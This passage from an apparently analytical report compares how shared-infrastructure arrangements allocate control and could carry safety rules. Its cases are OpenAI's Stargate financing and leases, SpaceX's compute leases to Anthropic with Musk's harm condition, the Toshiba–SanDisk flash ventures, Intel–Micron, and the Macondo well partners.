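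OpenAI still needed another company's credit. In July, Nvidia was discussing guarantees of $250 billion for the project, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Nvidia eventually agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion, covering the first 4.25 gigawatts. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI scrapped the lease and no other tenant came forward. OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia decides not to back the remaining capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026).

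OpenAI also has a financial interest in its landlord, SB Energy, which gave it warrants (rights to buy shares on set terms) in return for becoming a tenant. The warrants were worth about $5.5 billion by the end of June. OpenAI earns them in stages as SB Energy's market value rises, according to 李's *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, a Chinese-language account of SB Energy's draft share prospectus. The Ohio deal consists of 17 separate leases. SB Energy had no data centre in operation at the time and warned investors that it was "substantially dependent on OpenAI". In October it was considering delaying its share sale until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

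Oracle has taken on a good deal of the financial risk at its own sites. At the Stargate campus in New Mexico, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. On 20 November 2026, after raising $20 billion in debt and equity, Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract. It also dismissed in advance any media report to the contrary, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). Oracle described Abilene as nearly complete and said that its next large campus, Shackelford, had all its permits.

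### Control, credit and somewhere else to go

The dispute over control seems to have been the first thing to damage Stargate. SoftBank and OpenAI had overlapping claims to every site and published no term that settled whose claim would prevail. The best evidence for this explanation is Milam County, where the partners were able to sign a lease once ownership went to SB Energy and the design to OpenAI, after they had failed for a year to get the joint company going. Research on split control gives reason to expect this kind of trouble, but it mostly concerns ventures that had at least begun to operate.

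OpenAI's weak credit better explains why it became a tenant than why the venture stalled. With cheap loans, it would probably own some campuses by now. Without them, it had to go back to Oracle and SoftBank, which gave both more bargaining power over ownership. But its weak credit also gave OpenAI a good reason to make the joint venture work, since SoftBank had accepted financial responsibility for it. Money may still have contributed to the stall. Chen lists financial responsibility among the partners' disagreements, and Elon Musk had said from the start that they did not have the funds.

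The deadlock probably became permanent because both partners could easily build data centres without each other. By July 2025 OpenAI had arranged about $100 billion of data centre deals without SoftBank, as much as the venture had promised to spend at the outset. OpenAI had little or nothing invested in the joint company, so it lost little by ignoring it. SoftBank could likewise keep building through SB Energy. Partners who had sunk billions into a shared campus would have had a stronger reason to settle their differences, although each could also have used the other's investment to demand better terms.

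This reading depends on anonymous sources, and people involved in a dispute may overstate its importance. Katti's remark suggests that joint ownership may instead be a poor fit for a developer whose plans change every few months. If so, OpenAI might have abandoned even an agreement that divided control perfectly.

Stargate is also weak evidence about competitors. SoftBank and MGX were mainly financiers, and Oracle was mainly a supplier. Microsoft builds its own models, but it joined as a technology partner, not an equity funder. OpenAI's fellow equity funders had no rival frontier model to protect, so Stargate is much more useful as evidence about disputes over control than about rivalry. Two frontier developers sharing a campus could have the same arguments about sites and design, plus new ones about who can see whose training runs. But a partner like Google could borrow far more easily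 than OpenAI, which would remove one of Stargate's problems.

### A venture without a published safety rule

The partners do not appear to have published any safety or security rule for Stargate. The January 2025 announcement described the project as a way to protect America's national security, but it set out no duty to protect model weights or to test models before training. OpenAI's principles for PORTS-Pike cover energy costs, water, local jobs, community spending and software credits for students. OpenAI promises annual reports on hiring, community investment, water and energy, and plans a technical paper with Nvidia on keeping large clusters running reliably. In November 2026, days after the US midterm elections, it announced a further compact on data centres, which also concerns the surrounding communities (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political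 earthquake*). The private contracts very likely contain some security terms, since the machines will hold OpenAI's most valuable models.

Stargate therefore can't show whether a shared safety rule would have survived the venture's collapse, but it suggests that the founding agreement would have been a bad place to put one. A rule that bound only the joint company would have applied to a business with no data centres, while OpenAI trained its models in Abilene under a contract with Oracle. To cover the machines OpenAI uses, the partners would have had to write the rule into each lease or cloud contract.

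The landlords would then have to enforce it. Like Theseus's owners, SB Energy would be reluctant to suspend its main tenant. OpenAI's warrants make this worse in one respect, because a suspension that lowered SB Energy's share price would also hurt OpenAI, giving both a reason to overlook a breach. Nvidia's guarantee might make SB Energy slightly more willing to suspend OpenAI by limiting its losses if OpenAI left, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the guarantee would pay out after a suspension that SB Energy itself ordered.

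SB Energy might have more leverage if it had other AI tenants. Its arrangement with OpenAI is not exclusive, and at the end of August it had not found a tenant for a planned 900-megawatt site in Scurry County, Texas. If a competitor of OpenAI leased that site, SB Energy could write the same security terms into both leases, but the competitor would have to accept a landlord that OpenAI partly owns.

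## SpaceX's leases of computing capacity to Anthropic and other rivals

SpaceX leases computing capacity to several competing AI developers, whereas SB Energy depends on one for its rent. Since merging with xAI, SpaceX has also built a competing model of its own, Grok. SpaceX decides how to run the data centres, and the tenants do not govern them together. The leases are still a useful comparison because Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, publicly attached a safety condition to the largest one, with Anthropic. He said that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

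### The terms from May to October 2026

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. The company expected to gain more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). xAI had built the site to train Grok but had since moved training to the larger Colossus 2.

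Musk explained the decision in posts on X, which *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the next day. He wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to make AI good for humanity, and that it could take its machines back from any company whose AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

The price became public two weeks later, when SpaceX published the prospectus for its share sale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. In June, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, put the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia chips across both Colossus sites. It also stated that neither side could give notice until after the first three months.

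Musk had meanwhile described the deal as a 180-day lease, which The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated as contradicting the three-year figure. The two descriptions are fairly consistent. Neither side could give notice during the first three months, and ending the lease then required 90 days' notice, so each side could count on about 180 days. The lease would last three years only if neither side ended it.

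By October the deal was much larger. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, quotes the new terms from Anthropic's registration statement. Two agreements now have separate periods in which neither side can cancel.

| Term | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
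| Total if nobody leaves | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First chance to give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 and March 2027 |
| Earliest end | About early November 2026 | Early April 2027 and end of May 2027 |

The extra money presumably pays mostly for more machines, all of which Anthropic expected to have by December. SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since its final prospectus in June.

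SpaceX has two other large AI tenants. According to Parsewise's *A Story in Numbers*, Google owns about 5 percent of SpaceX and agreed to pay it about $920 million a month, or roughly $30 billion in total. Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, will pay $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Neither contract is publicly known to contain a condition about harm, although Musk's wording would cover any AI company that rents from SpaceX.

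### Musk's statement as a safety rule

It is unclear whether the condition is binding. SpaceX has not filed its agreements with Anthropic, but its June filing summarizes them. The summary covers the price, the notice period and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data, but includes no condition about harm. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the condition was also missing from the press release. The October terms quoted by Cape Fear Advisors concern money and dates. Cloud providers often reserve the right to suspend customers who break their usage policies, so the private contracts may contain something similar. If they don't, Musk was only stating how he intended to act, and Anthropic had not agreed to the condition.

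Musk would probably decide whether Anthropic's AI was harmful. Willison assumed so, and called the arrangement a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic. SpaceX's filing gives good grounds for that assumption. Musk is the chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and he is expected to hold about 82 percent of the votes after the share sale, enough to choose or remove most of the board. Nobody inside SpaceX could easily overrule him.

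Musk's opinion of Anthropic has also changed quickly. In February 2026 he called the company "evil" and "misanthropic". In May he wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they try to make their model Claude good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. This was a form of vetting, which a supplier of computing capacity with no interest in AI might not have done. But Musk did not publish what he had asked, what would have made him refuse the lease, or whether anyone at SpaceX had tested Claude.

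The condition also leaves most practical questions open. If thousands of people misused a model for fraud or hacking without its developer's knowledge, it is hard to say whether "their AI" would have harmed humanity. Nobody has said whether one serious incident would be enough to trigger the condition, or whether Anthropic would get time to fix the problem. There is no published appeal process and no outside tester to settle disagreements about the facts. The testing rule on North and South's imaginary campus would be much easier to apply, because it would only require checking whether a partner had run the tests.

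Reclaiming the machines might not stop the harm either. Anthropic owns its models and could keep running the harmful one on computers it rents from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though it would have less capacity and might have to limit customers' use. The threat of losing the machines could make Anthropic more careful beforehand, but reclaiming them is a weak way to contain a dangerous model that is already in use.

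The rule also isn't shared, because Musk promised no equivalent check on Grok and Anthropic has no published right to demand one. It covers harm caused by a tenant's AI but not harm caused by SpaceX's data centers. Willison points out that the gas turbines powering Colossus initially ran without Clean Air Act permits.

### Telling enforcement from commercial pressure

SpaceX has openly given commercial reasons why it might want its machines back. In late May Musk wrote that if compute became very scarce, SpaceX "might need it back at some point", though he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". In June he said SpaceX might renew the deal at a lower, equal or higher price, or let it end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. SpaceX also told investors in its filing that it can reallocate the capacity to its own projects.

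If SpaceX gave notice in February 2027 to end Anthropic's lease and said that Claude had harmed humanity, the best evidence of its motive would be what it did with the machines next. If it offered them back to Anthropic at a higher rent, the safety explanation would be very hard to believe. Using them to train Grok would be more ambiguous, because SpaceX would want to use the chips even if its complaint were genuine.

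A specific accusation would count in SpaceX's favour, particularly if a government testing institute or another independent body had found the same problem. An offer to restore the capacity once Anthropic had fixed the problem would also help SpaceX's case. It would count against SpaceX if Grok or another tenant's model had done something similar and SpaceX had not withdrawn the computing capacity used to run it.

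Once the initial periods are over, SpaceX can end the lease without giving a reason, so it doesn't need to make an accusation that Anthropic could dispute. An outsider might then have nothing to examine, and might be unable to tell a withdrawal made on real safety grounds from an ordinary business decision.

Commercial pressure can also lead a landlord to ignore a breach. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. A landlord that earns a third of its revenue from one tenant has a strong reason to overlook that tenant's breaches. An ignored breach would be even harder to spot than a false accusation, because the payments and the computing would continue.

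### What easy exit does to hold-up and to the safety condition

SpaceX told its regulator in a letter how easily it could replace Anthropic. On 29 May, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the Anthropic contracts. American rules require a company to file certain contracts on which its business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX replied on 1 June that it did not depend on the Anthropic contracts, and the SEC released the correspondence on 13 July, according to Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026) in *Post-mortem*.

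Cape Fear Advisors quotes two reasons SpaceX gave when arguing for a legal exemption. First, if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed" to other customers because frontier compute was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. Second, either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences". Seeking the exemption gave SpaceX some reason to understate the harm of ending the agreements, but Google and Reflection AI have since shown that there are other buyers.

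Easy exit protects SpaceX from one kind of hold-up. A landlord that builds for a single tenant usually has a low W, the value of its investment if talks fail, so the tenant can later press for a lower rent. While other developers are short of chips, SpaceX's W is close to the full value of the lease, so Anthropic would gain little by threatening to leave.

Anthropic also has some protection, because it could leave after 90 days without a penalty if SpaceX neglected the machines or raised the price. It didn't pay to build Colossus, so it has much less money invested there than an owner would. A half-owner of a campus would have to find a buyer for its stake before leaving.

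However, SpaceX can use the same clause. During a shortage of computing capacity, SpaceX can easily find other tenants, but Anthropic would find it hard to replace the machines in three months. SpaceX could therefore ask for more money and threaten to give notice if Anthropic refused. If the shortage ended, Anthropic would have the advantage, since SpaceX might then struggle to fill its data centres.

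A safety condition has less force when either company can easily end the lease. If SpaceX wrote in a demanding test, Anthropic could leave as soon as it had somewhere else to go. SpaceX can end the lease for any reason, so it does not need to define harm, gather evidence or accept an arbitrator. It may have a great deal of power over Anthropic during a shortage, but that power comes from controlling the chips and being able to end the lease on notice. The condition about harm adds very little to that power and gives Anthropic no standard for checking its own conduct.

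### How the longer lock-in changes this

The October terms prevent either side from ending the agreements quickly, at least for now. As of early December 2026, neither side can give notice on the first agreement until January 2027 or on the second until March 2027. Before those dates, SpaceX could recover the machines only if Anthropic consented or the contract gave it grounds to do so.

If the contracts contain a harm clause, it therefore matters much more now than it did in the summer. It could be SpaceX's only way out of the contracts without Anthropic's agreement, which would make it useful for real enforcement but also more tempting to abuse. Anthropic would have good reason to challenge its use in court, where SpaceX might have to identify and prove the harm. If the contracts contain no such clause, SpaceX has given up until spring the power that Musk said it reserved.

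For the few months of the lock-in, SpaceX cannot suddenly end the lease or raise the rent by threatening to give notice. But Anthropic cannot leave either, and it must keep paying for mediocre service unless the service is bad enough to count as a breach.

The notice clause then applies again, with more money at stake. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines when Anthropic's other capacity is due. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, and Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that before October 2027. SpaceX's capacity could be gone by the end of May. Anthropic has firmer commitments from Google, Amazon and others that begin sooner, but SpaceX's agreements, at $3.1 billion a month, are larger than Anthropic's average monthly commitment to any other supplier it names.

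Anthropic may well be the one to leave. It bought $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and told investors that this capacity cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. It plans to replace such purchases with its own long-term leases, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that Anthropic began signing these leases around the end of September, with $125.2 billion of rent due over five years. A safety condition at Colossus would gradually stop constraining Anthropic as the newly leased sites opened, unless the new landlords adopted it too.

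SpaceX's argument to the SEC also looks weaker than it did in June. SpaceX had argued that an exit was close and that it did not depend substantially on Anthropic. The exit is now further away, and if Bloomberg is right about the unnamed customer, Anthropic supplies more than a third of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX might still find other tenants, but finding enough to replace $3.1 billion a month would be much harder.

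### The case for renting from a rival

The commercial case for the deal was strong. Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an annualized rate of 80 times, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Anthropic rationed access and that its core services were available about 99.1 percent of the time, or almost 80 hours of downtime a year. Anthropic immediately used the new machines to relax some of its limits.

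SpaceX had spare capacity because Grok's users had never filled Colossus 1, and most of the site's cost was already spent. The Information reported that the company was using only 11 percent of its chips' potential, though Axios cautions that this could reflect inefficient software as well as low demand. A lease put the existing machines to use within weeks, whereas the Stargate partners spent a year failing to agree on who would control new ones.

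SpaceX has also long launched satellites for its competitors, and Musk cited those launches as the model for renting out compute on fair terms. Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, told Roytburg in May that the deal had an 80 percent chance of surviving two years. He attributed the remaining risk mainly to Musk's habit of changing his mind. His estimate covers only whether the lease will last, and it could easily run to 2029 without anybody applying the condition about harm.

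The safety case for a landlord like SpaceX is stronger than Musk's vague statement suggests. A landlord can credibly threaten to suspend a tenant only if it can afford to do so. Theseus and SB Energy could hardly afford it, but SpaceX has other customers and could use the chips itself. It also employs people who build frontier models and could understand a technical report about a dangerous one.

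SpaceX can afford to suspend Anthropic partly because the two compete, and SpaceX could use the machines it took back to train its own model, Grok. Having an independent judge decide on suspensions, with SpaceX carrying them out, could remove much of this conflict of interest. SpaceX could write the same tests and the same judge into its leases with Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, which would bring several rivals under one rule without joint ownership. SpaceX would also have to accept the rule for Grok, but its tenants have no vote with which to make it do so.

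## Toshiba and SanDisk's shared chip factories

SpaceX's tenants have no vote on how it runs its data centres. In Japan, by contrast, two makers of flash memory have shared control of their manufacturing for about 25 years while competing for customers. Flash memory chips keep data when the power is off, and are used in phones, memory cards and data centre drives. The original partners were Toshiba and SanDisk. Today they are Kioxia, which used to be Toshiba's memory business, and Sandisk, which has changed owners and now spells its name with a lowercase "d".

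Toshiba and SanDisk's ventures are the closest industrial match to a compute campus shared by rival AI developers. The plant costs billions and quickly becomes outdated, and each partner takes half of the output and sells its own products. In 2017 the partners fought over whether one of them could sell to a new owner without the other's consent, a question that would worry any owner of a shared compute campus.

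### Who owns, runs and pays for the factories

Sandisk's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to 3 July 2026, describes three jointly owned companies. The partners formed Flash Partners in 2004, Flash Alliance in 2006 and Flash Forward in 2010, each to equip a new factory in the city of Yokkaichi. Sandisk owns 49.9 percent of each company and Kioxia owns 50.1 percent. The companies now have machines in eight factories, six in Yokkaichi and two in Kitakami.

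The ventures own or lease the machines, but Kioxia owns the buildings and runs the factories. It makes wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) on the ventures' machines and sells them to the ventures at cost. The ventures resell them to the two partners at cost plus a small markup, and each partner can generally take half. Sandisk adds its own controller chips and software and sells the finished products in competition with Kioxia and others. The partners develop the manufacturing technology together and jointly own the results.

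Sandisk must pay half of the ventures' fixed costs even if it doesn't want the wafers. Its orders for the next three months are binding. When a venture decides to buy machines that it can't pay for from its own cash, Sandisk must fund about half of the shortfall. It also guarantees half of the ventures' equipment leases, which came to $923 million in July 2026. These terms are expensive for Sandisk when demand is weak. In the 2024 financial year, it used less than its full share of the capacity, which cost it $249 million.

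A similar term could make a safety rule easier to enforce on a shared campus. If a suspended developer still owed half of the fixed costs, the other owner could stop that developer's training runs without having to pay for its idle machines. A landlord that suspends its only large tenant has no such protection. The contract would have to cover suspension explicitly, though, because Sandisk's obligation applies when it chooses to buy less, and a developer locked out of its machines would probably dispute the bill.

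Neither partner can easily leave the ventures. While the ventures operate, the agreements restrict both partners from having other companies make flash memory for them and from making more than an agreed amount themselves. Sandisk can't build its own flash factory unless it takes over a venture's capacity. The agreements also limit transfers of a stake, and Sandisk warns its shareholders that these limits could deter a buyer for the whole company. If the partners don't renew a venture, they wind it up and divide what is left.

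The restriction on outside manufacturing is the term that would help a shared safety rule most. A developer that could train only on the shared campus could not avoid a testing rule by training elsewhere. But Anthropic, for one, has spent years spreading its work across suppliers and seems very unlikely to agree to such a restriction.

The partners own nearly equal shares of the ventures but do not have equal influence over daily operations. Sandisk describes its control as joint, but it concluded for accounting purposes that it lacks the power to direct most of the activities that matter to the ventures' economic performance. It also depends on Kioxia to buy enough insurance for them.

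### Toshiba has to sell

Toshiba's American nuclear subsidiary, Westinghouse, filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2017. Toshiba's liabilities exceeded its assets by 552.9 billion yen at the end of that financial year, Business Standard reported. A second such year could have led to Toshiba's delisting from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Toshiba weighing options in case chip unit sale not completed by March*. Toshiba therefore wanted to complete the sale of its memory business by the end of March 2018. Its chief executive expected the business to be worth at least 2 trillion yen, then about $18 billion, according to Fortune's *Toshiba CEO Pins Hopes on Sale of Chip Stake* (2017).

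Fortune (2017) reported that Western Digital, a maker of hard disk drives, had bought Toshiba's partner SanDisk in 2016 for about $16 billion and was desperate to keep Toshiba's memory business away from rival chipmakers. Western Digital also bid for the business.

Around 1 April 2017, Toshiba moved its memory business, including its stakes in the three ventures, into a subsidiary called Toshiba Memory, which it planned to sell. On 14 May, Western Digital (2017) announced that it had taken the matter to arbitration, in which a panel chosen partly by the two sides makes a binding decision. Western Digital argued that the agreements barred either partner from transferring its stakes without the other's consent, and that selling a subsidiary that held the stakes counted as a transfer. Its chief executive, Steve Milligan, called joint ventures "inherently intimate commercial relationships" and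 said the clause existed to keep either partner from being forced into a venture with a stranger.

Toshiba responded by returning the stakes to the parent company, effective 3 June, so that it could sell Toshiba Memory without them. StorageNewsletter's *Toshiba Resolved to Revert to Itself From Toshiba Memory Corporation* (2017) reports that Toshiba called the joint venture a "paper company" set up to invest in equipment. According to Fox Business' *Toshiba Acts to Speed Sale*, Toshiba said the venture held machines but not the plants, the engineers or the key manufacturing processes. Toshiba valued the stakes at no more than 5 percent of the bids. According to CDRinfo, Western Digital replied that the ventures' rights and assets were the core of what Toshiba had transferred, and that the arbitration would continue.

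If Toshiba had completed the sale on these terms, the buyer would have acquired the buildings and staff, while the old partners would have kept the machines. On a compute campus with the same structure, the buyer would employ the guards and control the doors, but might not be bound by a security standard that appeared only in the owners' agreement.

### The lockout

In June Western Digital also asked a California court for an injunction until the arbitrators could hear its case, according to Fortune (2017). Toshiba sued in Tokyo on 28 June, demanding 120 billion yen. In *Litigation Against Western Digital Corporation* (2017), Toshiba accused Western Digital of exaggerating its consent right in order to interfere with the sale, and of improperly obtaining trade secrets by transferring SanDisk employees who had access to them. Toshiba said it had let Western Digital see shared information because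 it assumed Western Digital would sign a contract about access, but that Western Digital had refused. Toshiba began blocking that access the day it sued.

Western Digital filed a second arbitration request over the lockout on 5 July. Western Digital's *Form 8-K* (2017) gives its account of what followed in the California courts:

- On 11 July the court temporarily ordered Toshiba to let certain employees back into the shared databases and to stop withholding engineering wafers and samples. Toshiba appealed and won a short pause, but the appeal court soon put the order back into force.
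- On 28 July the two sides agreed to an order that required Toshiba to give SanDisk 14 days' notice before it completed any transfer of its stakes.
- On 14 August the court replaced the temporary order on databases and samples with a preliminary injunction.

Western Digital presented these outcomes as victories "on these very matters", which somewhat overstates them. They protected its access to information and its chance to object in time, but no judge decided whether the sale needed its consent.

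The ventures kept operating, according to Milligan, but the arrangement for sharing information broke down and a court had to restore it. Incident reporting on a shared AI campus could fail in the same way, because an operator in a dispute with its partner also controls the logs the partner would need to see. The trouble began with an earlier sale, when Western Digital became SanDisk's parent and its people gained access to shared secrets before the two companies had agreed on terms for that access. Ideally, a new owner would sign the security rules before its staff get access.

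### How the deadline produced a settlement

On 20 September 2017, Toshiba chose a group led by the investment firm Bain Capital as its buyer. The group included SK hynix, a Korean chipmaker that competed with both partners. Western Digital objected that this increased the risk of leaks, and pointed out that two years earlier SK hynix had settled claims that it misappropriated technology from the ventures. The same day, Western Digital filed a third arbitration request because Toshiba planned to equip a new Yokkaichi factory, Fab 6, without SanDisk (Fortune, *Western Digital Ratchets Up the Drama Against Toshiba*, 2017).

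Toshiba had prepared for both objections. Its *Notice on the Signing of a Share Purchase Agreement* (2017) describes a 2-trillion-yen contract under which SK hynix would contribute 395 billion yen but have no access to Toshiba Memory's proprietary information. For ten years, SK hynix could not hold more than 15 percent of the votes. If the venture stakes were left out of the sale, their value would be deducted from the price and the sale would still go ahead, unless an injunction blocked the transfer of Toshiba Memory itself.

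Each side could still hold up the other and do it a lot of damage. The arbitration panel was in place by 5 October, and Western Digital told investors on its *WDC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* to expect a ruling on an injunction in early 2018. The final ruling might not have come until 2019, but a temporary order in February could have pushed the sale past Toshiba's deadline even if Western Digital later lost the case. Toshiba could have equipped the newest factory alone and let the old venture agreements expire, which they were due to start doing in 2021, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Western Digital, Toshiba Reach Settlement to End Chip Fight*.

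Toshiba and Western Digital settled in December. Toshiba (2017) announced that both sides would withdraw all their claims and that Western Digital accepted the sale to Bain's group. In return, Western Digital could invest in Fab 6 and, under later agreements, in a new factory in Iwate. The partners extended Flash Forward to 2027 and Flash Alliance to 2029; Flash Partners had already been extended to 2029. They also agreed on protections for each other's confidential information.

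The venture stakes moved to Toshiba Memory in January 2018, and the sale closed on 1 June, according to StorageNewsletter's *Toshiba Finally Completes $18 Billion Sale of NAND Chip Unit to Bain* (2018). The sale closed two months after Toshiba's deadline. Since the previous October, the company had been considering other measures in case of delay. Toshiba reinvested 350.5 billion yen in the buyer and received about 40 percent of its common stock.

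The consent right clearly had bargaining value, but because the companies settled, no arbitrator decided how far it reached. Western Digital had warned that SK hynix's involvement would put the ventures' secrets at risk, yet it ended up with more capacity, longer contracts and SK hynix as an investor in its partner. The added protections may have answered a sincere worry, or the worry may have been mostly a means of getting into Fab 6. An owner of a shared AI campus with a veto over a sale could likewise object on security grounds, then drop the objection in exchange for a larger share of the chips.

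### The ventures since 2018

Toshiba and Western Digital, which fought in 2017, are no longer partners in the ventures. Toshiba Memory became Kioxia and has since listed its shares in Tokyo, while Western Digital separated Sandisk into an independent company in February 2025. A study that followed Toshiba's stake, as the Spanish study did with its firms, would probably have recorded a withdrawal in 2018. Yet the ventures later equipped three more factories, which began production in 2019, 2022 and the 2026 financial year.

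On 29 January 2026, the partners extended their Yokkaichi agreements from the end of 2029 to the end of 2034 (Kioxia, 2026). All three ventures will now expire on the same day unless the partners extend them again. As part of the deal, Sandisk will pay Kioxia $1.165 billion between 2026 and 2029 for manufacturing services and continued supply, according to both companies.

That payment may be fair, since Kioxia otherwise manufactures at cost. It may also reflect Kioxia's stronger bargaining position as the owner of the buildings. AI data centres were driving up demand for flash memory, and Sandisk's revenue nearly tripled that financial year, to $20.2 billion, so Sandisk would have had a lot to lose from an uncertain supply.

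### Why the partners stayed together

Park and Russo found that competing partners are less likely to stay together, so the survival of these ventures is somewhat surprising. One explanation is that both partners would struggle without them. Sandisk gets all of its flash memory wafers from the ventures. The ventures account for about 80 percent of the capacity in Kioxia's factories, so Sandisk's half is roughly 40 percent of the total, which Kioxia would otherwise have to finance and fill by itself. Sandisk depends on the ventures slightly more, because if they ended, Kioxia would still have the factories and the people who run them.

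The partners also have little to agree on once they have divided the wafers, because each decides what to make from its half, whom to sell to and what to charge. This avoids the arguments over prices and customers that selling jointly would cause. They still have to agree on technology and investment, and Sandisk names a mismatch between the two companies' plans as a risk.

Leaving would also be costly, more because of the lost supply than the money already spent. By 2017 Western Digital counted more than $13 billion invested in the partnership over 17 years, according to StorageNewsletter's *Western Digital*. Sandisk now estimates that it could lose at most $2.9 billion through its involvement, not counting lost profits. But its business depends on the ventures' wafers and made an operating profit of $12.4 billion in the 2026 financial year, and Sandisk has no wafer factory of its own.

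Two frontier AI developers sharing a campus would also have separate products, but they would probably depend much less on each other, since the largest developers already rent from several suppliers. Smaller developers that could afford only one large site would be in a position more like SanDisk's.

### Intel and Micron part by agreement

Intel and Micron started a similar venture in 2005 and ended it in a more orderly way. The recitals of Micron and Intel's *Master Agreement* (2005) cite the high cost of flash factories and give each partner's reason for joining: Micron wanted to make more flash memory, in greater variety, and Intel wanted to enter the market with chips of its own design. Intel announced that the joint company, IM Flash, would manufacture only for its two owners.

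Intel left its joint venture with Micron in stages. In February 2012 it sold Micron its stake in two factories for about $600 million, roughly their book value, according to Micron. Intel took about half the price in cash and left the rest on deposit with Micron, to be refunded or spent on future chips. Intel and Micron's *Intel, Micron Update NAND Flash Memory Joint Venture* (2012) describes a supply agreement that let Intel keep buying from Micron, and the companies continued to develop technology together. CDRinfo's *Micron Exercises Call Option to Acquire Remaining Interest in IM Flash Technologies* (2019) reports that in January 2019 Micron exercised its right to buy Intel's remaining interest.

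A call option like Micron's settles in advance who may buy and who can start the sale, so a partner that wants to separate has less to sue about. Intel may also have found it easier to leave because its main business was processors, whereas Sandisk has little to sell without flash memory. Two cases are too few to show that such options prevent disputes.

Intel's orderly exit would have been worse for a safety rule in one respect. Once Micron owned everything, Intel had no vote it could use to defend a rule, whereas the angry partners in Japan both kept theirs. A rule written into the 2012 supply agreement could have outlasted the sale of the two factories, which matters when drafting exit terms. But it would have lasted only as long as Intel kept buying, and Intel would have had to care enough to enforce it.

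### Rules that protected the partners themselves

The Japanese ventures show that competitors can follow demanding common rules for decades, even when both partners change owners. But the rules that Sandisk describes in its annual report concern costs, output, investment and confidential technology. The closest thing to a public safety rule is an agreement to share the cost of cleaning up pollution from the factories in certain circumstances, and Sandisk has made no payments under it. The agreement covers who pays after an accident but does not set a standard for how carefully Kioxia must work to prevent one. The full contracts may well contain safety procedures for the plants, but the partners' public dispute was about other matters.

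Rules about money and output are comparatively easy to sustain because a breach hurts the other partner, who soon notices missing wafers or an unpaid bill. Leaked technology is harder to detect, but it hurts both partners, so both have reason to prevent it. A rule to protect model weights on a shared campus would have similar support, since each developer wants its own model kept secure.

Western Digital went to arbitrators three times in 2017 because it stood to lose something each time. But a rule that requires outside testing before a large training run mostly benefits people who own no part of the shared campus. If North and South, the campus's imaginary owners, both wanted to skip the tests, neither would have a reason to file a complaint.

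## The Macondo oil well and owners who left safety to the operator

An oil spill, like an accident with an untested AI model, mostly harms people who own no part of the business. US law tries to correct this by making a well's owners pay for the damage, including owners who took no part in the drilling. The 2010 blowout at Macondo, a well in the Gulf of Mexico, is a good test of whether that liability gets partners to watch one another. BP ran the well. Its partners were Anadarko, an American oil company, and MOEX, a subsidiary of Japan's Mitsui Oil Exploration. Both left the drilling to BP, and both paid for the spill.

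### One operator and its paying partners

Exploratory wells are expensive and may find nothing, so oil companies often share them, even with rivals. They can do this without forming a company. They buy shares in the right to drill and sign a joint operating agreement, a contract that makes one owner the operator. The other owners, called non-operators, pay their share of the costs and take their share of the oil.

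BP held 65 percent of Macondo, Anadarko 25 percent through two of its companies, and MOEX 10 percent, according to the three firms' *Ratification and Joinder of Operating Agreement* (2009). BP had the "exclusive right and duty" to carry out the work, and it chose the rig, the staff and the contractors. The other owners could direct BP only through the votes that the contract provided for.

BP had to work as a prudent operator would, but it was not liable for its partners' losses unless it deliberately did wrong or was grossly negligent, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. This limit looks harsh on the partners, but a company might refuse to operate a well if it had to cover everyone's losses from every mistake.

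A separate clause on health, safety and the environment required BP to obey the law and manage risks with the kind of systems that the industry generally used. This made ordinary industry practice the standard and left BP to apply it.

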